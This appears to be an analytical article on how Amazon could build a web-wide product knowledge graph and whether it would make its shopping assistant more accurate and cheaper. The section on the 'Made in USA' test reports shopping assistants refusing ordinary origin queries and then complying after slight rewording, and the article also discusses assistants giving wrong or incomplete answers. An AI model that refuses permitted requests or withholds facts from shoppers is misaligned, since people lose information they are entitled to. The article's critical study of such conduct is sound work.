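A product graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this filter", "fits" and "that vacuum cleaner". An invented example shows how much work can go into one triple. A company named Dunmere makes vacuum cleaners and a replacement filter for them, the DF-210. Three websites list the filter:

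| Website | Title of the listing | Identifier | Machines it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmere's own site | Exhaust filter DF-210 | Barcode number in the page's code | Swift 4 and Swift 4 Pet, in a table |
| Shop A | Dunmere Swift replacement filter, washable | The shop's own stock number | "All Swift models", in the description |
| Shop B | DF210 cartridge, genuine part | Barcode visible only in a photo of the box | Not stated |

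A shopper with a Swift 4 Pet wants to know which filter to buy and where it is cheapest. To answer her, the software has to treat the three listings as one product and connect that product to the machines it fits.

### Finding product pages

A crawler starts from web addresses it already has, fetches those pages and follows their links to others. Many shops also publish a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of their pages. Much of what the crawler fetches is of no use, such as category lists, help pages and returns policies, so software identifies the product pages by signs like a price or an add-to-basket button. The same product can appear at several addresses, for example once for each colour.

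The crawler might find Dunmere's page through the sitemap and the two shops' pages through their lists of vacuum cleaner parts. If Shop B asks crawlers to stay away and Amazon complies, the shop's price never enters the database. A shop that sends a product feed skips this step.

### Barcodes and markup

The number printed under a barcode is a Global Trade Item Number, or GTIN. It has 8, 12, 13 or 14 digits, and the last is a check digit, which software calculates from the others. For a 12-digit number, the software multiplies every other digit by three, starting with the first, and adds the rest. The check digit brings the total up to a multiple of ten. For example, the digits 01234567890 give 85, so the check digit is 5. This catches any single mistyped digit, but not a valid number that a shop has copied from the wrong product.

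Shops can put the GTIN in the page's code with schema.org markup, a shared set of labels that identify the brand, price and other details for software. *The WDC Schema.org Data Set Series* (2023) describes a public collection of this data covering 3.1 billion entities from 12.8 million websites, although many of these entities aren't products. Selvam and Kejriwal (2020), in *On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons*, call the collection's product data "a golden opportunity" for researchers and small companies. Amazon could use it too, as could anyone building a rival database.

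Software could match listings by GTIN alone if every listing had a correct one, but many have none, or have only a stock-keeping unit (SKU), a number that each shop assigns for its own use. SKU 88121 may be a filter at one shop and a kettle at another. *How Much Product Data Can Machines Actually Read?*, an article from the software vendor Net Solutions, reports that use of the SKU label in product markup rose from 21% to 60% over five years. Much of this growth does little to help software match listings across shops.

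It is also hard to tell how complete the markup is. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduces monthly figures from Google and schema.org on how many websites use each label. These are broad ranges of website counts, so they don't show how many products have a GTIN or how many GTINs are correct.

In the filter example, only Dunmere's page gives the software a GTIN directly. Even if all three pages did, the number would identify the filter but not show which vacuum cleaners it fits.

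### Extracting attributes

The software next has to extract fields such as brand, part number and diameter from each page. Tables are often the easiest part, because pages on one website usually share a layout. Dong's slides describe how software can use this shared layout. It finds a page about something already in the database, checks where the known facts appear, and uses those positions to train a model that extracts new facts from the site's other pages.

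In her tests on ten film websites, the model was almost always right about titles and directors but less reliable for genres. On IMDb, 98% of the films it extracted for actors were correct, but it found only 47% of the films listed on the pages. Shops' pages are probably harder for it to read. Amazon kept working on the problem. In 2020, Dong gave a conference talk on extracting facts from the web, which Amazon Science's *Ceres* presents as part of Amazon's effort to build a product graph.

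Free text needs a different method. In "Ben & Jerry's black cherry cheesecake ice cream", a model has to label "ice cream" as the type of product and "black cherry cheesecake" as the flavour. Dong, He and colleagues (2020), in *AutoKnow*, describe the system Amazon built for this kind of work. AutoKnow had five modules:

1. The first added new types of product to Amazon's taxonomy, its tree of categories.
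2. The second worked out which attributes apply to each type and how much they matter to buyers.
3. The third filled in missing values from titles and descriptions.
4. The fourth removed values that looked wrong.
5. The fifth found different words for the same thing, such as "choc." and "chocolate".

The resulting graph held more than a billion facts about more than 30 million products in the grocery, health, beauty and baby departments. It was large for its time, but extraction was far from reliable. In a test on 4,000 types of grocery product, the third module found 58% of the flavours, and 71% of its answers were right.

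Because AutoKnow covered only Amazon's own catalogue, it did not need to find pages on other websites or match listings between shops.

Language models have since made extraction much cheaper and more flexible. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Amazon. For each product category, a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, chooses 20 attributes that help shoppers tell products apart, such as pump pressure for coffee machines. It then extracts their values for 100,000 example products. The researchers use these examples to train Qwen3-4B, a model less than a hundredth the size, which extracts the values for the rest of the catalogue. The small model saves time by filling in all 20 fields at once, which is possible because finding one value, such as a blender's wattage, rarely depends on another, such as its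 colour.

About 85% of the small model's answers were correct, roughly the same as for the large one. A language model graded the answers for 20,000 products, and people who checked 500 products arrived at the same figure. But a third of all answers counted as correct because the model left a field blank when the listing didn't contain the information, and those blanks don't help a shopper compare products. The model gave a wrong value in about 2% of answers and missed a value that was in the listing in another 3.5%.

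The small model processed 30 million products in 36 hours for about $5,000, compared with $63,000 for the large model. At the small model's rate, a billion products would cost about $167,000, which is trivial for Amazon. Web pages would cost somewhat more, because the researchers used catalogue entries with titles and descriptions already separated from menus and advertisements. They also tested only English text.

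Shop B's barcode appears only in a photograph, so a system that reads only text would miss it. The people who checked Vedula and colleagues' results found the same problem with quantities shown only in product images. Models that process images and text together can help, and in principle could read the number on Shop B's box. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) is one of several recent papers on using such models for shopping.

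Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) finds that the scoring method affects results more than the choice of model or instructions. Valid values often count as wrong because their format or wording differs from the answer key. For example, "30 ounces" might count as a mistake if the key has "30 oz".

### Matching listings of the same product

Entity matching means deciding whether two listings describe the same product. The obvious method, comparing every listing with every other, requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* listings, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of listings. The table below assumes, for illustration, a billion listings and a million comparisons a second. Dong and colleagues put the number of existing products in the billions, with millions more appearing every day.

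| Method | Pairs to compare | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every listing with every other | About 5 × 10^17 | About 16,000 years |
| Sort listings into groups of 100, then compare within each group | About 5 × 10^10 | About 14 hours |

Researchers call the sorting step blocking. It reduces the work by a factor of ten million, but if it puts two listings of the same filter into different groups, the software never compares them. In practice a listing can go into several groups, which lowers that risk but increases the number of comparisons.

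*Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) compares two main ways to choose which listings to check against each other. The first looks for shared words. It is fast and can distinguish a 128GB phone from a 256GB one, but it can miss that "PS5" and "PlayStation 5" are the same console. The second turns each listing into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar listings end up close together. It handles synonyms well, but it also puts the PlayStation 4 right next to the PlayStation 5. Combining the two usually finds the most true matches, though often by a small margin. On listings from Amazon and Walmart, the combination kept 89% of the true matches, compared with 86% using words alone and 88% using meaning alone.

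The software can use the part number to match the manufacturer's page for the Dunmere filter with Shop B's listing, once it ignores the hyphen in "DF-210". Shop A doesn't give the part number, but its listing would probably land in the same group because of the words "Dunmere" and "filter", along with every other filter that Dunmere makes.

A second model then compares each pair more closely. It might use the diameter, material and photographs to match Shop A's listing to the DF-210. If the software links listing one to listing two, and two to three, it will normally treat all three as the same product, so one false match can merge the records of two different filters.

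Researchers usually score matching with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches found). It runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares designs using 1,215 training runs. The table gives its results on three sets of product listings for a model trained on examples and for one used without that training. "Hard cases" are mainly pairs of different products with very similar descriptions.

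| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, trained | GPT-4.1-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy, from two online shops | 0.944 | 0.872 |
| WDC Products, 20% hard cases | 0.889 | 0.873 |
| WDC Products, 80% hard cases | 0.839 | 0.822 |

GPT-4.1-mini is an old and fairly small model, so newer ones can probably do better. The untrained model's scores are encouraging for a world catalogue, because nobody could prepare training examples for every type of product.

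In these tests, the model reads both listings together. Processing each listing once and reusing the result for every comparison takes less computation, but the same researchers found that it reduces accuracy. On the harder WDC set, a model of the same size scored only 0.694 with this method.

Scores can be far lower when software has to find the candidate pairs itself. Karapiperis and colleagues tested the whole process without training any model on the task. Their best score was 0.872 on Abt-Buy, which has about a thousand products on each side, but 0.186 on a WDC set that pairs 100,000 listings with two million. On the WDC set, blocking, the step that selects candidate pairs, reduced 200 billion possible pairs to a million but lost about 30% of the true matches. Only about 11% of the pairs that the best method then accepted were correct.

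One reason is that true matches are much rarer among the candidates. Suppose a model finds 84% of true matches and wrongly accepts 3.5% of all other pairs. If 18% of the pairs are true matches, as in the WDC sets that Zhang and colleagues used, about 84% of the pairs it accepts will be right. If only 1% are true matches, which is plausible for groups of 100 listings, only about 20% of the pairs the same model accepts will be right.

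Amazon could score higher than 0.186. Karapiperis and colleagues got that score using one modest server, kept ten candidates for every listing however few true matches it had, and left out large language models because of their cost. The language model they tested on Abt-Buy checked about four pairs a second. At that speed, 50 billion pairs would take one such server about 380 years, or 10,000 of them about two weeks. A smaller type of model was about 75 times faster. Amazon would probably use fast methods for most pairs and large models only for the doubtful ones.

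### Placing products in a taxonomy

Shop A may file the filter under "Spare parts" and Shop B under "Cleaning", so the database needs a single taxonomy, for example one that puts vacuum cleaner filters under vacuum cleaner parts. A product's type also determines which attributes it should have. A filter needs a diameter, and flavour applies to snacks but not shampoo.

AutoKnow found new types in product titles and customers' searches, then used data on what customers looked at and bought to attach them to broader types already in the tree. *Building product graphs automatically*, Amazon Science's own summary, reports that the number of facts in the graph grew by almost 200% for the four departments, which Amazon calls consumables. The research paper makes a narrower claim, that the number of types grew to 2.9 times its previous size, from about 6,700 to 19,000, an increase of 190%. Amazon's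 summary probably describes this growth in types as growth in facts. The summary also reports that AutoKnow identified product types with 87.7% accuracy, which is the average share of product type labels that human reviewers judged correct.

A simple tree doesn't suit every product. Dong and colleagues give the example of a hunting knife, which belongs with both knives and hunting gear. The Dunmere filter could likewise go under vacuum cleaner parts or air filters, and shoppers might look in either place.

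Amazon would also have less evidence about what shoppers do when building a world catalogue. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large knowledge databases, lists searches, clicks, purchases and ratings among the inputs to Amazon's product graph. Amazon has few such records for products it has never sold. Shop Direct may provide some. Amazon can see which outside products people search for and click on there, but not necessarily what they buy after leaving Amazon.

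### Adding relations between products

The published research on AutoKnow barely covers the relations between products that World Product Graph is meant to record. Dong and colleagues deliberately limited AutoKnow to what they call a broad graph, which links products to their attributes. Such a graph can record that a filter is white, or store "Swift 4" as text, but it has no direct link from the filter to the vacuum cleaner. The relations they tested were between words and categories, such as "choc." meaning "chocolate", and more than 90% of these synonyms were correct.

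For the filter, the database would need triples like these:

- DF-210 *fits* Swift 4
- DF-210 *fits* Swift 4 Pet
- Swift 4 Pet *is a variant of* Swift 4
- DF-210 *replaces* DF-200, an older filter
- Crevice nozzle CN-3 *is an accessory for* Swift 4

Dunmere's table is the best source for the "fits" triples, but after extracting the text "Swift 4", the software still has to match that name to the right vacuum cleaner in the database. This is another case of entity matching, and a short name in a table provides little information for the match.

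Variants are often easier to identify, because they tend to share a brand and model name and differ in one or two attributes, such as colour. A manufacturer may announce which product replaces which. Purchase records can also help. If many people who own a Swift 4 buy the DF-210, it probably fits, although people also buy products together that aren't designed to fit each other, such as vacuum cleaners and dish soap.

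Software can infer some relations from others. If the DF-210 replaces the DF-200, it probably fits every machine that took the older filter, but the DF-200 may not fit newer machines. A red Swift 4 almost certainly takes the same filter as a grey one. The Pet model might have a different motor, so the software shouldn't assume the same filter fits without evidence from Dunmere.

### Correcting errors

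AutoKnow's cleaning module compared each value with the rest of the listing. It could flag a chocolate whose flavour was "1 lb. box", or a shirt whose colour was "100% Cotton". To train the module, the researchers used common values that were probably right, and made false examples by swapping in values from other products or fields. The module removed about 1.77 million values for two attributes. About 90% of the removals were correct, so it also deleted about 177,000 good values.

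Dong and colleagues checked three attributes in each of the four departments after AutoKnow had finished. Depending on the attribute and department, the value was still missing or wrong for between 21% and almost all of the products. Newer language models should do better, but even Vedula and colleagues' 2% rate of wrong values would leave about 400 million errors in a database of a billion products with 20 attributes each.

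People can't check that many values. *SynthAVE* (2026) tests a panel of seven language models, each with three sets of instructions, on products in Italian, German, Spanish and French. It estimates that checking a million products this way would cost about $23,000, compared with $100,000 to $500,000 if people did it. Vedula and colleagues' system extracts the data for a million products for about $167, so checking them all with the full panel would cost more than a hundred times as much as extracting the data. A company would therefore probably check only a sample, or the values that look doubtful.

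Contradictions between sources are harder to settle, because each value can look reasonable on its own. Dunmere lists two machines that the DF-210 fits, while Shop A claims it fits every Swift. Ten shops may have copied the same mistake from one supplier, so counting sources doesn't settle which is right. The software can give more weight to the manufacturer on fit and to each shop on its own price. It should also record where every fact came from, so that it can remove a bad source's claims later.

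Even the manufacturer isn't always the best authority. Dunmere may have forgotten to update its table when it launched another vacuum cleaner that takes the same filter. It also has little reason to confirm that a cheaper filter from another company fits its machines. The database would have to rely on measurements, customers' reviews or the other company's word for that, and a mistake would leave a customer with a filter she can't use.

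### Keeping prices and stock current

A filter's diameter hardly ever changes, but its price may change several times a day. The database therefore has to store the product separately from each shop's offer, as with the DF-210, which has one diameter but three prices.

To fetch a billion product pages once a day, a crawler would need to make about 11,600 requests a second. If each page were 100 kilobytes, it would download about 100 terabytes a day. Even then, a price could be almost a day old. If Shop A cut its price from $14 to $11 an hour after the crawler's visit, a shopper might buy from Shop B for $12 without learning that Shop A charged less.

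Crawling less popular pages less often would save most of this work. If the crawler fetched 5% of the pages daily and the rest once a month, it would need only about 950 requests a second. Vedula and colleagues at Amazon have a similar plan for attributes, with new products processed daily or weekly and the whole catalogue monthly. That schedule is reasonable for wattage or diameter but far too slow for prices. Product feeds are better suited to prices because a shop can send a change as soon as it makes one, so Amazon has good reason to want feeds even from shops it could crawl.

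### Products that are still hard to match

Products without identifiers remain difficult to match, especially when their listings are long and vague. A handmade lamp or a shop's own-brand filter may have no number that anyone else uses, so the software has only the description and photographs. Karapiperis and colleagues saw this difficulty in a set of Amazon and Google listings, many of which had no model number. GPT-5 found between 14% and 26% of the true matches, depending on how the researchers chose the candidates. Gemma, a smaller model that ran on their own server, found nearly 80%, but only about 39% of the matches it proposed were right.

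Bundles make it harder to decide what counts as the same product. If a third shop sells two DF-210 filters in one box, the box normally has its own GTIN. Merging it with the single filter would make the filter look twice as expensive, but keeping them entirely separate could hide a bargain. The sensible solution is to link them with a relation such as "contains two of", which requires the software to detect the quantity. Promotions make that harder, as Karapiperis and colleagues found offers such as "40+20 Free" inside product names. Shops also differ in what they count as one product. One may use a single number for every colour of a vacuum cleaner, while another gives each colour its own.

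Product names can be misleading when software compares regional versions. Dunmere might sell the Swift 4 in Germany under another name, with a different plug and voltage but the same filter. The software would have to list the two vacuum cleaners separately and still link both to the DF-210. A snack can also have the same name in two countries but a different recipe, and a shopper with an allergy needs the ingredients of the version she can buy.

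## Would better product data make Amazon's AI assistant more accurate and cheaper?

Amazon's own shopping assistant, introduced as Rufus in February 2024, would probably be the first to use World Product Graph. According to PPC Land, Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+, its AI voice assistant, on May 13, 2026, and renamed the result Alexa for Shopping. Shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant works from the search bar. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that it appears by default and can answer an ordinary search with an AI-written comparison. That change may explain part of the rapid growth in the assistant's use, but it also exposes people to the assistant's mistakes when they only meant to search.

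Amazon's staff wrote in the planning document that many of the assistant's answers were factually wrong or incomplete and that customers lacked the expertise to notice, according to ПРАЙМ. They also wanted to cut the cost of answering, and Slashdot lists cheaper models among the database's possible benefits. Companies normally have to choose between accuracy and low cost, because larger models tend to give better answers but cost more to run. The staff's claim that better data could achieve both is plausible for questions of fact, such as which filter fits a vacuum cleaner, but shoppers also ask many other kinds of questions.

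Mistakes that customers don't notice are especially hard to fix because customers can't report them. A shopper who orders the wrong filter finds out when it arrives, but one who reads that a coffee machine has a steel boiler may never learn that it is aluminium. During Rufus's first year, after a Washington Post columnist called the assistant "mostly useless", Amazon encouraged customers to press the thumbs-down button under unhelpful answers. Its spokesperson described customer feedback as the best way to improve the service, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong*.

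Amazon also has less commercial reason to fix these errors, because a customer who believes a wrong answer won't feel let down by the assistant or lose trust in it, at least until the product disappoints her. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study in which people who saw incorrect advice felt much more strongly that the service had failed them. The results suggest that lost trust, more than the error itself, may determine whether they keep using the assistant or buy what it recommends.

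### The 97% figure

Amazon dismissed these findings as out of date and put the assistant's accuracy at about 97%, ПРАЙМ reports. Amazon may well have fixed many of the faults its staff described. In one announcement about Rufus, it reported more than 50 technical upgrades and new features.

But outsiders don't know what the 97% measures. It could be the share of whole answers that were right, or the share of individual facts within them. The questions might have been easy ones about price or harder ones about compatibility, and the graders might have been people or another AI model. How Amazon treated omissions also matters, because the document listed incomplete answers as a problem, and an assistant can get a high accuracy score by leaving out whatever is difficult.

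An answer that uses several facts is much more likely to contain an error than any one of those facts is to be wrong. If each fact is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, an answer that uses five facts has a 0.97^5, or about 86%, chance of being entirely right.

| Facts in the answer | All right, if each fact is 97% accurate | All right, if each fact is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
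| 3 | 91% | 97% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |

Comparing two vacuum cleaners by price, weight, noise, battery life and warranty takes ten facts. If each fact were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, about a quarter of such comparisons would contain a mistake. To get 97% of five-fact answers entirely right, Amazon would need each fact to be right about 99.4% of the time.

Errors in real product data are unlikely to be independent. If a seller filled in one field carelessly, the others are probably unreliable too, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer answers, and more answers have none. If each answer uses five facts that are each 97% accurate, the share of fully correct answers is between 85%, if no answer contains two errors, and 97%, if the errors always occur together.

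If the 97% refers to whole answers, the assistant is much better but still makes many mistakes. If each of the 400 million customers who used it in a year asked one question, it would give about 12 million wrong answers.

### Figures from outside Amazon

Some outside figures are far worse. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. Amazon's assistant wasn't tested, so the result doesn't contradict Amazon's claim. The difference between 14% right and 97% right is too big to be explained by the quality of the assistants alone. The choice of questions and the marking can both change such a score enormously. For example, a strict marker might fail a useful answer because one price in it was a day old.

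*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest. This is weak evidence of inaccuracy, since a shopper can turn down an accurately described coat because she dislikes the colour. People also reject most of the products they see on an ordinary shelf.

To test the document's claim, researchers would need to compare the same assistant with and without the extra product data, and neither of these figures comes from such a comparison.

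### How a stored fact replaces an inference

A shopper with the invented Swift 4 Pet vacuum cleaner asks which filter she needs. On a product's page, according to Amazon, Rufus generated answers from listing details, customer reviews and community Q&As. With only that material, an assistant has to do something like this:

1. It searches for filters whose listings or reviews mention the Swift.
2. It reads what it finds, which could be several thousand words.
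3. It works out whether "All Swift models" includes the Pet, and how much weight to give a reviewer who had to force the filter in.
4. It writes an answer.

If the database already contains the triple "DF-210 fits Swift 4 Pet", ordinary software can find the vacuum cleaner, follow the link to the filter and give the model one line of text. The model then only has to turn that line into a sentence. Both versions are retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant material and a language model uses it to answer.

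A smaller model may therefore be enough. The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it processes. A model a tenth as large that reads a tenth as much text needs about a hundredth of the computing. Amazon still has to work out which filter fits, but it can do that once, with a large model if necessary, and reuse the result for every customer who asks.

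Amazon says Rufus already uses a "knowledge graph of product attributes and customer preferences" and a router that chooses among several models as questions come in. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers* explains that the Rufus team tries to use the best model for each task while balancing cost, speed and accuracy. Easy questions about Amazon's own products may therefore already go to a cheap model. World Product Graph would save money mainly on questions that Amazon's current data doesn't cover, such as those about compatibility or products Amazon has never sold.

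Outsiders don't know what an answer costs, so the value of that saving is hard to estimate. Saving one cent per answer would save Amazon $10 million per billion answers. By comparison, internal planning documents projected that Rufus would indirectly contribute more than $700 million to Amazon's operating profit in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027, according to Fortune's (2025) account of Business Insider's reporting. Those projections included revenue from advertisements inside the answers. Amazon says the assistant had helped customers "billions of times" before it became Alexa for Shopping, so the saving could become substantial if use keeps growing as fast as it has. For now, though, Amazon probably gains more from a better answer that leads to a sale than from a cheaper one.

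The small model in Amazon's attribute research roughly matched a far larger one, but this supports only part of the argument because the researchers had trained it for that one narrow task. Answering customers is more varied, since they misname products, ask two things at once and leave out important details. A direct test would compare a small model with the graph to a large one without it on the same customer questions, and Amazon doesn't seem to have published such a test.

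### Where lookups fail

The best evidence on structured data comes from an Amazon experiment that combined the company's product data with web search. According to AMALYTIX, a software vendor that wrote about the research, Amazon's catalogue suits questions about prices, dimensions, ingredients, ratings and availability, but the assistant may need the web for safety guidance, independent tests or expert recommendations. The web was the least reliable source in the experiment. Whole pages worked better than search-engine snippets, but they were still harder for the assistant to interpret than structured product information.

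This supports the idea of converting web pages into a graph before anyone asks a question. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of structured data, because a price is easier to report correctly than safety advice in any format. A more informative test would give an assistant the same facts once as a web page and once as database fields.

The experiment also found that the assistant could change or drop details while combining information, which better data alone won't fix. The method that produced the most cited claims did not produce the most accurate product statements. Even if a graph correctly linked the DF-210 to the Swift 4 and the DF-200 to an older machine, a model could still swap the two numbers in its answer. A small model may be more prone to this, which would offset some of the benefit of using one. For simple questions, Amazon could avoid the risk by inserting the stored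 value into a fixed sentence.

Missing entries cause a different problem. If the graph has no "fits" link between the DF-210 and a newer vacuum cleaner, the filter may not fit, or nobody may have recorded that it does. Software can't tell which is true unless the database also records which models the filter doesn't fit, or that the manufacturer's list is complete. A careful assistant would tell the shopper that it has no information, rather than guess or treat the gap as a "no", which could lose Amazon a sale.

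A wrong entry can do more damage than a wrong review. An assistant that reads twenty reviews may find that nineteen disagree with the mistaken one. If it relies on a single stored fact, every customer who asks the question gets the same wrong answer, with no sign of doubt. Amazon has already had trouble with automatically generated product data. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the experience of Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery on her own website. Amazon used an experimental AI tool to duplicate her listings, and the copies were not always accurate. Orders rose at first, but then people started complaining.

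Many shopping questions also have no single right answer that a database could store. One of Amazon's examples for Rufus is whether a cordless drill is easy to hold. A database can supply the drill's weight and grip width, but the answer depends on the customer's hand. Fortune (2025) reports that when Bloomberg asked several assistants, including Rufus, what to buy mom for Christmas, the top suggestion was a cozy bathrobe. Perplexity's assistant suggested a $20 wooden photo frame from Etsy. More complete data on bathrobes would not have helped any of them predict what a particular mother would like.

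*Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions* (Aduri, 2026), a position paper on Amazon's research site, criticizes retrieval systems for treating every query as if it had a correct answer. If half of a drill's reviewers find it comfortable and half don't, an assistant that presents only one view misleads people, even if it quotes the reviews accurately. For such questions, Amazon would do better to show that reviewers disagree and who holds each view, such as people with small hands.

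### The "Made in USA" test

In July 2026, two researchers at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy published *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), the most detailed outside test of Amazon's current assistant, Alexa for Shopping. They examined how it and Walmart's assistant, Sparky, handled questions about where products were made. They also looked for listings that had "Made in USA" in the title but another country, or the word "imported", in the country-of-origin field.

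Baratta (2026), in The American Prospect, describes one of the researchers' sequences of requests. When they asked Alexa for Shopping for a fly-fishing reel made in the USA, it replied that it had no access to that information. When they dropped the condition, it offered plenty of reels, but not the American-made ones they wanted. Changing "made in the USA" to "in USA" produced American reels. The assistant also readily listed products made in China. PPC Land reports that the Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute reproduced the effect of the rewording. Sparky was also inconsistent. It first declined to assess the "Made in USA" claims on products in a shopping cart, then ranked the same products by confidence after a small change to the request.

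Both assistants could detect contradictory listings. According to Leong (2026), in *Amazon And Walmart AI Ignore 'Made In USA' Retail Fraud, Study Claims*, the imported origin was often in the "fine-print specification fields". Meyer and Harris found dozens of mislabelled products and wrote that "the limiting factor was our time, not the availability of examples", according to Adams (2026), in *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud*, an article for an American manufacturing advocacy group. False labels are therefore easy to find, but Meyer and Harris were looking for them, so their examples don't show what share of all listings are false.

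Amazon disputed the conclusions. Its spokesperson told News 12 that it "is incorrect" to suggest that Amazon intentionally withholds country-of-origin information (*Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle*, 2026). The spokesperson said Amazon shows this information on product pages when manufacturers or sellers provide it, and is working to help the assistant give it more accurately. Amazon also said it requires sellers to provide accurate information and acts against violations.

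Missing data can't explain this reply, because changing two words produced a list of American reels. Meyer and Harris called the refusal "an engineered block, not a genuine data gap". It probably was engineered, since it followed a particular phrase.

Their explanation of the motive is much weaker. They argue that Amazon wanted to protect its overseas sellers, citing the assistant's own description of the policy. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible business reason without any information about the real one. Amazon could also have had a legal reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reserves an unqualified "Made in USA" claim for products made "all or virtually all" in the country. In July 2025 it warned Amazon and Walmart about sellers who made such claims falsely. Amazon might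 then have stopped its assistant from repeating the phrase as a precaution, without having a similar worry about "Made in China". Sparky told the Journal that an earlier refusal was "overly cautious", which fits the legal explanation better but is no more reliable as evidence of motive.

Better data would help with the contradictory listings. Alexa for Shopping can detect that a T-shirt's title and its origin field disagree, but it can't determine from the listing which is right. A graph that included the manufacturer's records might resolve the contradiction, unless the manufacturer made the false claim. Amazon would still have to decide whether the assistant should warn shoppers who hadn't asked where the shirt was made, and each warning could lose Amazon a sale.

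## What would brands supply, and what would they get in return?

Manufacturers are the best source for many facts about their products. Amazon has "signed up" Coca-Cola and the German drug and chemicals company Bayer, among others, to contribute product data, according to a document by Amazon staff that Reuters described in The Jerusalem Post. Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes Tide detergent, seems to have been at an earlier stage, because Reuters mentions only a trial and a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" that Amazon held.

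"Signed up" is Reuters's paraphrase, so it could mean anything from a contract to an informal promise to share data. Reuters doesn't say whether the P&G trial had begun. None of the three companies responded to Reuters, and no terms are known, including which products and countries the data would cover, whether Amazon would pay for it, and whether Amazon could pass it on to other companies' agents. P&G held an investor day on November 19, six days after the Reuters article. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) covered jobs and automation in the supply chain.

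These companies are slightly odd first partners for a database about how products relate to one another. Shoppers don't need compatibility information for a can of cola, and Amazon already sells many of these companies' products. But the companies make many versions of the same products, and other brands might join because of their reputations.

### What a manufacturer knows that a crawler can miss

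A crawler can't collect facts that no public page contains, and it has trouble with facts that differ from page to page. Reuters names no individual products, so the examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Product type | What the maker could supply | Why a crawler might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soft drink (Coca-Cola) | The ingredients in each country, and every can, bottle and multipack | Shops use one name, and often one description, for different recipes |
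| Allergy tablet (Bayer) | Active ingredients, doses, age limits and warnings | The details may appear only in a photograph of the box or in a leaflet |
| Laundry detergent (P&G) | Which formula is current, which scents P&G has dropped, and what it will launch next | Shops leave old descriptions up, and future products have no page yet |

Small differences between products matter. Bayer's Claritin-D contains a decongestant that ordinary Claritin doesn't, and the decongestant can be risky for people with high blood pressure. Software that merged the two because of their similar names could give a shopper dangerous advice.

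Detergent has a less serious version of the same problem. On P&G's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Shailesh Jejurikar said the original Tide liquid had just had its biggest upgrade in over two decades, at the same price (AllMind, *Q4 2026 Procter & Gamble Co Earnings Call*). A shop's page from before the upgrade describes the old formula, and a crawler couldn't detect the change from the name or price. P&G could mark the new version as the replacement for the old one. It could also send early details of new products such as Tide evo, a detergent made of fibres that it is now introducing across the US. But it would have good reason to withhold those details until launch, because competitors would like to see them too.

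Even the maker may not have all its product data in one place. Coca-Cola mostly sells concentrate and syrup to bottling companies, many of them independent, which make and package the drinks in their own territories, so some details of local packs may be in the bottlers' systems. Consumer Goods Technology reports that Coca-Cola's chief executive, Henrique Braun, has said the company is still at the beginning of aligning its data. If Coca-Cola has agreed to supply Amazon with data on all its products, it may need time to assemble it.

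### How the data already reach shops

Manufacturers have been sending product data to shops for decades. Many use standards from GS1, the non-profit organisation that also manages barcode numbers. Its Global Data Synchronisation Network connects databases called data pools, which various companies run. A record travels through it roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer enters a product's details in its data pool, with the barcode number and the country where it sells that version.
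2. The pool adds a short entry to a central GS1 registry, which lists where each full record is.
3. A retailer subscribes, through its own data pool, to the products it wants.
4. The manufacturer's pool sends the full record, and later any changes to it.

The country field lets two recipes with the same name have separate records. The standard also has fields for ingredients, allergens, availability dates and replacement products, although manufacturers don't always fill in the optional ones. Many brands use separate software for photographs and marketing text, which prepares a feed in the format each shop requires.

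A large brand could therefore send Amazon a continuous feed without much new technology. The main change would be the range of products covered. A manufacturer normally sends a retailer data on the goods that retailer sells, to help it order, store and display them. For World Product Graph, the manufacturer would also have to send records for products Amazon doesn't stock, such as a drink sold only in Japan or a large pack made for one warehouse chain.

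With those records, Amazon's assistant could tell a shopper that the detergent she remembers has a new name, or that the version she bought on holiday has a different recipe. Amazon would still have to get prices and stock levels from shops.

Feeds from big brands would do little to help Amazon catalogue difficult items such as handmade lamps and small firms' spare parts. Coca-Cola's products already have barcodes and appear on thousands of websites, so feeds from a hundred companies of its size would mostly add detail about familiar goods.

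### Why a brand might take part

The simplest reason for brands to supply product information is accuracy. When an assistant gives the wrong dose or ingredients for a product, the brand may lose a customer or face a complaint, even though it did nothing wrong.

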